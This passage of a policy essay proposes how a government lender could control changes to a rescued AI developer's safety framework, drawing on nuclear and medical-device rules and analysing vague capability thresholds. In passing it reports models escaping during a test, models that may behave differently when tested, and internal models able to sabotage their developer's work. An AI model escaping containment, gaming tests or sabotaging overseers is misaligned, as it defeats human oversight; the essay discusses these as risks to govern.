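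When the review period starts also matters, because a reviewer who can keep calling a filing incomplete can postpone the deadline indefinitely. The contract could allow one request for more information, after which the period would run even if the reviewer still considered the filing incomplete.

### Nuclear plants and the eight criteria

American nuclear plants change equipment and procedures constantly, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not approve each change. Its rule is 10 CFR 50.59, which appears in the online edition of federal regulations as eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The rule takes as its baseline the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen and the evidence that its safety systems would cope. A plant can go ahead without approval if the change leaves the technical specifications in its licence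 alone and meets none of eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment first if the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report covers, or in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction (two criteria);
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of either (two criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result (two criteria);
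- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation that the report used.

According to an NRC staff paper (NRC, 1997), the licensee determines whether a change to its plant meets the criteria. It must write down its reasoning, keep the records, and send the NRC a brief summary at least every 24 months, so the NRC may first learn of a change long after the plant has made it.

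The owner of the San Onofre nuclear plant in California replaced its steam generators largely under this rule, without asking the NRC to approve the new design. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the plant never ran again. A fuller review might also have missed the flaw. But a company short of money would be more tempted than a utility to decide that a change needs no approval.

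Most of the criteria would be hard to apply to an AI developer because they depend on a document that lists the possible accidents and estimates how often each would happen, and developers have nothing comparable. For example, a reviewer could not say whether a new filter causes "more than a minimal increase" in a risk that nobody has estimated.

The criterion on methods would transfer well, though. Under it, a plant may alter an element of its approved method only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". A rescued developer that wanted to replace one biology test with another would have to show that the new test was at least as likely to raise an alarm, or ask for approval. A rule like this would have applied to Anthropic's early replacement of the autonomy tests named in its policy. It would also cover changes in what the company does, since 10 CFR 50.59 applies to equipment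 and procedures as well as the wording of a report.

Under the nuclear rule, each change a plant makes becomes part of the report against which it judges the next one, so a series of minimal increases could add up to a large one. The rule may also soon loosen. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a 2026 proposal, would let plants use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change methods without review if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their computer models. A lender that likes the present criteria should copy them into the contract, because if the contract only refers to the regulation, its terms might change when the regulation does.

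### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles the same problem differently. The maker of a medical device normally needs a new review before making a significant change. Since December 2022, however, the U.S. Code has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make any change consistent with the plan without applying again. The device must be safe and effective even if the maker never changes it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify the agency if the device does not work as intended.

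The scheme is especially useful for devices that contain AI, because makers expect to retrain the AI on new data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA's earlier guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), explains that the methods should include acceptance criteria that the maker sets in advance. An approved plan can also cover changes that software makes automatically.

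A rescued developer could file such a plan for changes to its filters. For example, the plan might let it replace a filter whenever the new one blocks at least as many attacks, on a fixed set and on a fresh set supplied by the lender. The developer would run both filters together for two weeks, and if the new one performed worse in that time, it would restore the old one and tell the lender. The government would review the method once, and the developer could then upgrade its filters every month without asking.

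Plans of this kind work only for changes that somebody can foresee. Nobody writing Anthropic's policy in 2023 could have planned for its biology tests failing to show whether a model was dangerous. Advance approval therefore suits filters, tests and security tools better than thresholds or promises to halt.

The device law also keeps the baseline for comparison fixed. A maker can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has since changed under an approved plan, the comparison must be with the version that the FDA originally cleared. A rescue contract could apply the same principle by having the reviewer compare each request with the text the parties signed, as well as with the latest approved version. The reviewer could then see when a series of small changes, each harmless compared with the previous version,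 adds up to a large weakening.

### Notice for strengthening, consent for weakening

Another NRC rule fits a safety framework better than the eight criteria do. It covers each plant's quality assurance programme, which is the plant's written account of how it checks its own work. The plant may change the programme without approval as long as the change does not reduce the commitments the NRC accepted.

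In the 1990s the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, petitioned to replace this test with the criteria of 10 CFR 50.59. According to NRC staff, it complained that plants found the "reduction in commitment" standard difficult to use. In NRC (1998), the staff agreed that plants should be free to make more changes of little safety significance, but rejected the 50.59 accident criteria as the test. That seems right for AI too, because a framework, like a quality programme, consists mostly of promises about procedure, and it is easier to see that a promise has been weakened than to calculate how that changes the odds of a disaster.

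In a 1999 rule the NRC addressed part of the complaint by naming six kinds of change it considers administrative and routine. The list also appears in the newer rules for plants licensed under Part 53, in eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*. A plant may, for example, adopt a more recent standard that the NRC has approved, delete text that duplicates a standard it already follows, or use generic job titles that clearly show what the person does. It may also reorganise its staff if the people who check quality stay sufficiently independent of cost and schedule.

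Google DeepMind's 2025 switch from three named councils to an "appropriate governance function", which Zhu coded as a weakening, shows how such a list would work. The change would probably not qualify for the NRC's exemption for generic titles, because the new phrase does not show who decides or what they do. "The executive committee responsible for release decisions" would be much more likely to qualify.

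The Part 53 rules also give silence two different meanings. If a plant wants to reduce a quality commitment, it must submit the affected pages with the reason and its grounds for thinking that the programme still meets the legal criteria. The change counts as accepted after 60 days if the NRC has not replied. If the plant wants to make its emergency plan less effective, or to weaken its security plans, it must apply for a licence amendment, and no deadline turns silence into approval. Changes that do no harm need only a report, within 30 days for emergency plans and two months for security plans. A rescue contract could adopt the same division:

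> The Borrower may strengthen any commitment in Schedule 1 at any time, and shall notify the Lender within five days. A change that weakens, removes or moves a commitment requires the Lender's consent. The Lender shall answer within 30 days. If it does not, it has refused any change to a threshold, a duty to halt or a security measure, and has accepted any other change.

Whether a change needs approval has to depend on its effect, not its form. OpenAI's competitor clause and the passage that let DeepMind weigh its risks against those of competitors were both new text, but Zhu coded them as weakenings because they created exceptions to existing duties. If additions didn't need approval, a borrower could undo a promise by adding a sentence.

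### The rule applied to real revisions

Zhu's counts show how much work the asymmetric rule would create. The consent column covers commitments the developer weakened, removed or relocated, and the notice column covers those it strengthened or added.

| Revision | Consent | Notice only | Total material changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 30 | 86 |
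| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 21 | 27 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 70 | 81 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 20 | 44 |

If a reviewer spent one working day on each weakening, Anthropic's version 3.0 would take more than eleven weeks to review and DeepMind's version 3.1 just over one week. Meta's revision was nearly as large as Anthropic's but would have needed far less review, because most of it was new commitments. A rule requiring consent for every material change would have treated Meta's and Anthropic's revisions alike.

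The 56 changes in Anthropic's revision varied widely in importance. Anthropic dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights, the files that make up the model, in some circumstances where it could not secure them. It also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The old policy called for a full assessment when a model had advanced by a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements. The new policy replaced this with Risk Reports every three to six months. A reviewer might well accept a fixed schedule as simpler, though a model can improve a lot in three months.

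Trades like this are awkward to approve one change at a time. A reviewer could welcome the Risk Reports, which require only notice, not approval, and refuse to give up the old triggers. A borrower who expects that might never offer the reports. The contract could let the borrower group changes that concern the same risk for a single decision. It should not allow grouping across different risks, because a borrower could then offer more paperwork on biology in return for weaker security.

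Some revisions are too large for this procedure. Of the 69 commitments that Zhu traced from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, only nine carried over to version 3.0 without a material change, compared with 23 of 39 in DeepMind's version 3.1. A borrower that wants to replace nearly everything is asking for a new agreement, so the lender should review the full schedule, with no 30-day deadline.

### Mixed changes, moved promises and emergencies

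Some changes strengthen a commitment in one way and weaken it in another. For example, Meta's new rule for its "high" risk threshold drops the ban on release but requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate. Zhu found 54 mixed changes and counted them as weakenings. If mixed changes needed only notice, a borrower could avoid the consent requirement by attaching a small improvement to every weakening, so requiring consent is safer. If the two parts can be separated, the borrower could put the stronger part into effect at once and wait for a decision on the weaker one.

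Moving a promise to another document is rarer, with eight cases in Zhu's data, but easy to miss. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described plans for security audits, which the company expected to include independent validation of its risk assessments, sample checks of its controls, and tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 left these plans out. The nearest counterpart Zhu found is a shorter statement in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic's account of the revision doesn't link the two. Under a rescue contract, a moved promise should count as kept only if the new document is also in the schedule and the new wording is at least as strong. The audit promise would not count as kept, because its new wording is weaker.

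Emergencies need an exception, because a company under attack cannot wait 30 days. Most urgent fixes add protection, so the borrower only has to notify the lender of them, but some require the borrower to switch something off, such as a filter that attackers have learned to exploit. A separate NRC rule lets a plant depart from its licence in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would be enough. A safety contract could copy that test. The borrower would act first, tell the lender within 48 hours, and restore the old safeguard after 14 days unless the lender agreed otherwise.

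A developer may also urgently need to loosen a safeguard, though this is rarer. A filter against hacking requests might block hospital engineers trying to close a security hole that criminals are already using. The same exception could let the developer temporarily loosen the safeguard for named customers. It should not cover lost sales or a rival's new product, because a struggling company can always call these emergencies.

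### Who would do the reviewing

The obvious reviewer in the US is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within NIST that tests AI models. In 2025 it replaced the US AI Safety Institute, which Congress had allotted up to $10 million in 2024. CAISI has tested American developers' models under voluntary agreements and published evaluations of Chinese ones. This experience is relevant, but CAISI has never ruled on the wording of a developer's promises, and reviewing a revision like Anthropic's on top of its other work could overwhelm it.

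Sorting the changes takes few people. Zhu did it for twelve revisions with AI help, and two Claude models that re-coded a sample agreed with Zhu on the direction of each change, with a score of 0.92 where 1 is perfect agreement. They were following Zhu's codebook, which made agreement easier. A government that used this method should not use the borrower's model to sort the borrower's changes. Deciding whether to consent is harder, because the reviewer may have to judge whether one test of biological skill is as good as another. The contract could charge the borrower for outside specialists, much as the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. If the company is living on public money, the government would in effect be lending it the fee, but the reviewers would still have their own budget.

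Slow review would hurt an AI developer more than a power station operator, because a model can lose its lead within a few months. A borrower that cannot sell its newest product may not repay the loan. The asymmetric rule limits the damage, since the borrower can keep releasing models under the old framework while it waits. Delay hurts it only when the old framework blocks a release. In those cases a failing company will press hardest for a quick answer, but the government will also most need to take its time.

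A recent federal case gives some idea of how long approval might take. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). That is quick for a government but a long time for a company to go without its best products.

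That action also shows that the government can stop a model without lending to its developer. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

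These powers apply to models one at a time and don't govern the developer's framework, so a rescuer still needs to require approval for changes to it. In early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was declining to release details of how the voluntary testing framework works. Under a written change procedure, a borrower would at least know what it had to show. Change approval could become just as secretive, so the contract should require the reviewer to publish each decision and the reasons for it, with security details removed.

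The two systems could also conflict if Commerce ordered a rescued developer to withdraw a model, because the company might then miss its financial deadlines. The contract should extend those deadlines, as it would for a safety pause.

### When the government wants weaker safeguards

A government that has lent billions to an AI developer is more likely to be repaid if the developer releases profitable models soon. If the Treasury were asked to approve a looser threshold that would allow such a release, it would be judging a safety question in which it had a large financial stake. If the government had taken shares instead, it would profit directly from the release.

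Congress faced this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until critics persuaded Congress to split it, and the NRC took over regulation in 1975. A rescue could divide the work similarly. The Treasury would hold the loan, and a separate body with no duty to recover the money would decide on changes to the framework. CAISI would need more independence than it has now to fill that role, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry and took the June action against Anthropic.

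A government may also want looser limits for its own purposes. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary into military systems. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under another law.

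The two restrictions were conditions on the use of Claude, not part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the case is imperfect evidence about frameworks. Anthropic was also a supplier that could sue and find other customers, whereas a company that depended on the government for its next loan instalment would have been in a much weaker position. In the same week, on 24 February, Anthropic had voluntarily loosened its scaling policy. So a borrower may weaken its safeguards on its own initiative, or it may resist a government that is pushing for weaker ones, and a consent clause helps only in the first case.

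The contract could let the lender refuse a change but bar it from demanding one that weakens a safeguard, or from making a payment or waiver depend on such a change. It could also include the developer's restrictions on military and surveillance uses in the schedule, so that removing one would require a formal request and a published decision.

All such clauses are limited because the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. If the government and the borrower both wanted a lower threshold, they could sign an amendment, and nobody else would have the right to object. Congress could make such changes slower and more visible by requiring 30 days' public notice before any weakening takes effect, or by giving an independent body a veto that the Treasury could not waive.

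## Setting minimum requirements

A reviewer who can only approve or refuse changes to a developer's safety framework cannot add commitments that the framework lacks. If the framework never mentioned testing a model before staff start to use it, the reviewer cannot require that testing. Minimum requirements fill such gaps. The government writes them into the rescue terms, so the developer cannot lower them by editing its framework.

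The drawback is that officials have to decide what the requirements should be. California's law and the EU Code already set some minimum duties, but they mostly require a developer to have a certain kind of framework and follow it.

### Measures, results and processes

A government can prescribe a measure, require a result or require a process.

The contract could prescribe specific safeguards, such as requiring two named employees to approve every copy of a model's weights. It could also require central control over the outside applications and software updates that staff install, which version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy recommends for the whole industry as a precaution against opportunistic theft. An inspector could check either measure in a day. But a borrower could comply with both and still leave a larger security gap elsewhere, and specific measures go out of date. Anthropic stopped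 listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid".

When the government requires a result, it states what the safeguards must achieve and leaves the method to the borrower. One of Anthropic's goals could serve as a template. The company wanted an internal method that found jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The company declared the goal met on 6 October, nearly three months early.

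In that case Anthropic both set the test and marked it. A required result means little if the test is unreliable. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test ran. An AI model might also behave differently under test, even if its developer didn't intend it to.

When the government requires a process, it tells the borrower to look for its own risks, record what it finds and act on it. The scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this management-based regulation in 2003 and argued that it can work well where regulators struggle to measure results and firms differ a lot. Both conditions apply to AI developers. The EU Code relies heavily on this approach. According to the copy of the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a full assessment has four steps: the company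 identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again.

A company can go through all four steps and do each of them badly. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside check, roughly once a year, on whether the company followed its main procedures, but this check will not cover "substantive outcomes". A lender that required only a process would likewise learn little more than whether the company had followed it.

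### A sample list

The five clauses below are invented, but most of their content comes from existing documents.

> 1. Schedule 3 sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control. The Borrower shall use them regardless of what its own framework says.
> 2. The Borrower shall test each new model against every threshold before its staff use the model in their work, and again before it releases the model.
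> 3. The Borrower shall give the Lender a written risk assessment every three months, and before it releases any model significantly more capable than its last.
> 4. An outside reviewer accepted by the Lender shall read each full assessment and publish an opinion within 30 days.
> 5. The Borrower shall not weaken any safeguard that limits a risk in Schedule 3 until 12 months after it has repaid the loan.

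Developers already agree on some of the risk areas in clause 1. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, eleven covered cyberattacks (if Cohere's malware category counts), and six covered AI that automates AI research. Loss of control was the least common. Naver and xAI named it, Google DeepMind had a category for misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), and Magic covered models that copy themselves onto other servers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for compulsory tests in all four areas, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In the essay that Axios reported on, Amodei wrote that policies such as transparency laws, which Anthropic had supported, "are not enough".

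Several developers describe the biological threshold in similar terms, as serious help to someone with a basic scientific education, but measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind with a world without generative AI. A minimum requirement needs a fixed baseline like these. If a borrower could compare its model with whatever rivals already sold, the extra help would shrink with every rival release, and the model might never reach the threshold.

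The Code also requires companies to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached, so there is always a next threshold, and to estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. A lender would want that forecast because it shows when an expensive decision is coming.

Clause 2 goes further than most frameworks. Nine of the twelve set out when or how often the developer would test, and only seven committed the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities. If a test doesn't do this, it can make a dangerous model look weak. The Code requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. It also requires lighter tests earlier, at chosen points such as a certain stage of development or amount of computing power.

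Internal use deserves fuller treatment because some of the dangers arise there. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that a company relies on heavily and that have enough access and independence to sabotage its work. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how they train and test its successors. The policy gives Anthropic 30 days after deciding that certain internal models qualify to publish a discussion of them, and staff may have used the models for weeks by then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does include a section on a review before internal deployment. A lender could make such a review compulsory.

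Even clause 2 would not have prevented OpenAI's July incident, in which models escaped during a test. To prevent such an incident, the Code's lighter checks would have to start during training, and the contract would need a rule on how securely the borrower isolates its tests.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the obvious template for clause 3. Version 3.0 requires each report to set out the ways a model could cause catastrophe, the evidence about its abilities, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify it. The August report breaks its case on misaligned models into eight claims, one of which is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Separating the claims makes it easier for a critic to find the one that fails.

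Clause 4 is stricter than Anthropic's current practice. Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model, meaning one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and the public version of the report omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. A borrower could avoid review by publishing nearly everything, which would be good, or by deciding that none of its models was that capable. The clause removes both conditions. It could keep Anthropic's rules on independence, which exclude reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar firms.

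Clause 5 has no real equivalent in a developer's framework, since no developer has owed a government rescue money. The closest match is Anthropic's plan to keep "equally or more robust measures" against misuse of its models for biological and chemical weapons. The clause covers only safeguards against the risks in Schedule 3, because a ban on weakening anything would freeze the whole framework. Other changes could go through the approval procedure.

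Clause 5 includes the extra 12 months because borrowers can repay early. In June 2009 ten large American banks returned $68 billion of rescue money, partly to escape the limits on pay. A developer close to releasing a dangerous and profitable model would have a similar reason to refinance. If the government gave a guarantee or bought shares, the period would have to run from the end of the guarantee or the sale of the shares.

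| Requirement | What an inspector can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Whether the borrower uses the government's wording | Whether a model has crossed one |
| Tests before internal and public use | The dates of the tests, of first use and of release | Whether the tests drew out all the model can do |
| Written risk assessment | Whether it arrived on time and covers every model and threshold | Whether its reasoning is sound |
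| Outside review | The reviewer's finances, access and published opinion | Whether the reviewer was thorough and candid |
| No weakening | Whether a safeguard is still running | Whether a replacement protects as well |

Inspection can show whether the borrower did the work, but not whether it did the work well. It is still useful because a missing test or a late report is hard to dispute, and a company in trouble is likely to let paperwork slip before it openly defies its lender.

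### Why one firm may be unable to hold back alone

Anthropic gave up its implied promise to pause because it thought a pause by one developer could make things worse.

1. The danger to the public depends on every advanced model in the world, not on one company's.
2. A company that stops to build safeguards removes only its own share of the danger.
3. Its rivals carry on without strong safeguards, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".
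4. The careful company falls behind and can no longer do useful safety research or influence the rules.

Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding who must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

The argument depends most on its third step, because a pause might persuade rivals to stop too if the danger is obvious. But when tests can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous, as Anthropic found with biology, competitors can easily treat a pause as a chance to catch up.

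Anthropic also believes that rivals copy each other's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, other companies then became much more interested in that practice. The two beliefs are compatible if rivals copy only the practices that cost them little revenue. A developer can publish risk reports or admit outside evaluators without losing many customers, but it would lose many if it stopped training for a year.

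Events in 2026 suggest that a strong company can slow its development a little. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", moved more than 100 staff to safety work and asked Congress for rules. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), which suggests that investors did not panic, though one day's share price proves little.

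These delays lasted weeks, and neither company was failing. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. In September he proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, Anthropic would unilaterally admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. The second step would need government support because some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging", presumably under competition law.

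The argument's source is a reason for caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public. The leading company loses least from a general slowdown. A rescued borrower would have its own motive for claiming that it could not hold back alone, since that would be the easiest excuse for asking the lender to relax the terms.

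### Rules that bind only the rescued firm

If the government applied the five clauses only to the developer it rescued, they might protect the public very little. A firm that needs rescuing has quite possibly fallen behind, in which case its rivals' models will cross most thresholds first. If the firm then held back its own models, customers who wanted the missing abilities would buy them elsewhere, and the government would have weakened its own borrower.

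But the collective-action argument applies more strongly to some requirements than to others. Testing, writing assessments and paying a reviewer take staff time and perhaps a few weeks per model, and Anthropic already does much of this whatever its rivals do. The argument applies most strongly to a duty to stop development. The sample list contains no such duty, so it would have to come from the borrower's own framework or from an extra clause. That clause would not be new, since most frameworks already have conditions for halting development.

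Some dangers also come from one company alone. If thieves copy the borrower's model, or its agents break into a hospital's network, the harm is no smaller because a rival is equally careless. Security and containment rules are therefore worth imposing on a single firm.

A rescue also changes the fourth step of Anthropic's argument, which assumes that a careful company has a business to lose. A company in rescue would have lost its business without the government, and the lender can pay it to continue safety research during a delay. Taxpayers then bear the cost. Officials should say so when they set the terms, because a minimum requirement that delays revenue will probably make the rescue larger.

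The federal government could apply the same minimum to every company that takes its aid. The Treasury set a partial precedent in October 2008, when it put $125 billion into nine large banks on the same terms so that accepting the money would not single out the weak ones. A common rule for loans, guarantees, chip subsidies and share purchases would reach more developers than a rule for rescues. It might also avoid the legal difficulty that Amodei mentions, since each company would be accepting a government condition instead of making an agreement with its competitors. However, the richest developers could decline the aid, and no condition on American money would bind a Chinese developer.

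The White House already has a possible starting point. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "police yourselves". But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it did, a rescue contract could build on duties that the borrower's main American rivals also had.

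Another reply is to make the most expensive duties depend on what rivals do. The contract could start with modest duties and add a duty to halt once the main rivals are under one too, or it could start with the duty to halt and allow relief if rivals carry on. The difference matters when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, which Anthropic expects to be common. With modest duties as the starting point, missing information leaves the borrower free to proceed. With the duty to halt as the starting point, it leaves the borrower waiting. A lender worried about catastrophe should choose the second design and make the borrower prove its case:

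> If a rival has released a model at the same threshold without comparable safeguards, the Borrower may ask the Lender to suspend the Borrower's duty to halt. The duty continues until the Lender agrees in writing.

Anthropic's policy suggests what such a request should contain. Version 3.0 covers cases where Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are already dangerous. Anthropic must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the total. A borrower would probably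 ask for relief less often if it had to sign a statement like that.

### When the minimum becomes the most anyone does

If the rescue terms set a minimum, the borrower's finance department can cut safety work down to that level. Before the rescue, staff could argue for stronger monitoring because nobody knew how much was enough. Afterwards, a colleague could reply that the government had already settled the question. Rivals might also describe the rescue terms as the official standard and do no more than they require.

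A minimum that applies to every aid recipient is more likely to be weak, because the weakest company has to be able to meet it. Drafting from common practice also makes a weak minimum more likely. If officials include only what most developers already promise, the list will be easy to agree on but will change little. A longer list could draw on criteria such as SaferAI's, though even the best developer scored poorly on those.

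The type of rule affects how far above the minimum a company stays. Banks normally hold more capital than regulators require, because losses are unpredictable and falling short is costly. A borrower whose filters face surprise attacks from outside testers would have a similar reason to keep a margin. A borrower that only has to file a quarterly report has no such reason, since the report is either filed or not.

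The EU Code tries to keep its minimum requirements up to date. Its recitals recognise that companies will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They also recognise other methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is too long for a rescue loan, but a contract could apply the same formula at each six-monthly review. Even then, the minimum would rise only if some developer kept improving its safeguards.

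Legal liability gives companies another reason to do more than the minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal AI law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Rescue terms should follow the same principle. Otherwise a developer sued over a disaster could argue that it had met every condition the Treasury set, and that the Treasury had therefore approved its conduct:

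> Compliance with these requirements is not a defence to any claim by a third party. The Borrower shall also meet any additional or stricter requirement in its framework or in any law.

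## Deciding whether a loosely defined threshold has been crossed

Most of the expensive duties in a safety covenant would depend on a threshold finding, a formal decision that a model has, has not, or may have crossed a capability threshold. A bank that limits a borrower's debt can check the accounts to see whether the borrower has exceeded the limit, but capability thresholds describe what a model could do in the world. Developers wrote them for their own staff, who could use judgement and rarely had to defend it. In a rescue, the same wording could determine whether a company may sell its best product.

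### Words that leave room for judgement

A model with tools meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and build working "zero-day exploits", which are attacks on previously unknown flaws, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given "only a high level desired goal". The framework doesn't define "many" or "hardened".

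Other developers' thresholds have similar gaps. The readings below are illustrations, and a lawyer could argue for any of them.

| Threshold | Wording | Reading that is easier to cross | Reading that is harder to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | "many hardened" systems | A few well-protected programs | Dozens of systems across several industries |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | "without human intervention" | Nobody directs the individual steps | Nobody touches the run once it has started |
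| Anthropic, AI research | "could compress" two years of progress into one | It could if the company reorganised its work around the model | It already does, as staff now use it |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Half as fast again as in 2020–2024 | Twice as fast as last year |
| Google DeepMind, automation | "any team of researchers at Google" | At least one team | Every team |

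When OpenAI announced its finding on Astra, it loosely paraphrased its own wording, describing a model that works "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs help twice a day would fit that description but arguably not the original. The looser reading made OpenAI more cautious, because it made the threshold easier to cross. A borrower in trouble could choose the stricter reading to avoid crossing it.

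A more basic problem is that Anthropic's threshold, in version 3.0 of its policy, applies once "we determine" that a model could speed up progress that much. Read literally, this makes the company's decision the trigger, so a model could have the ability for months without crossing the threshold. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and without that detail a lender could not enforce it.

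In September 2025 Google DeepMind revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The revision removed the threshold's only figure, a doubling, which was just an example but gave outsiders something to argue from. Less obviously, it also cut "can or" from the wording in Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development. Being able to speed up research is therefore no longer enough for a model to be covered. The threshold applies only after the speed-up has happened, when the extra security may be too late.

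The change of baseline from "2020-2024 rates" to "historical rates" matters too, because the historical record can come to include years in which progress had already sped up. Suppose progress ran at a rate of 1 until 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026. The 2026 rate would be double the 2020–2024 rate but only a third higher than the previous year's. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the "historical rates" wording, and the company acknowledges in it that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

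### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's assessment of Astra is the best recent example of a developer applying a vague threshold to a real model, because the company published its conclusions as it reached them.

- **7 August 2026.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had been looking at the results for only a few days.
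- **1 September.** OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.
- **3 September.** It released the model with stronger safeguards, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first.

The evidence came from automated tests and expert assessment. Astra scored 100% on a test of known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

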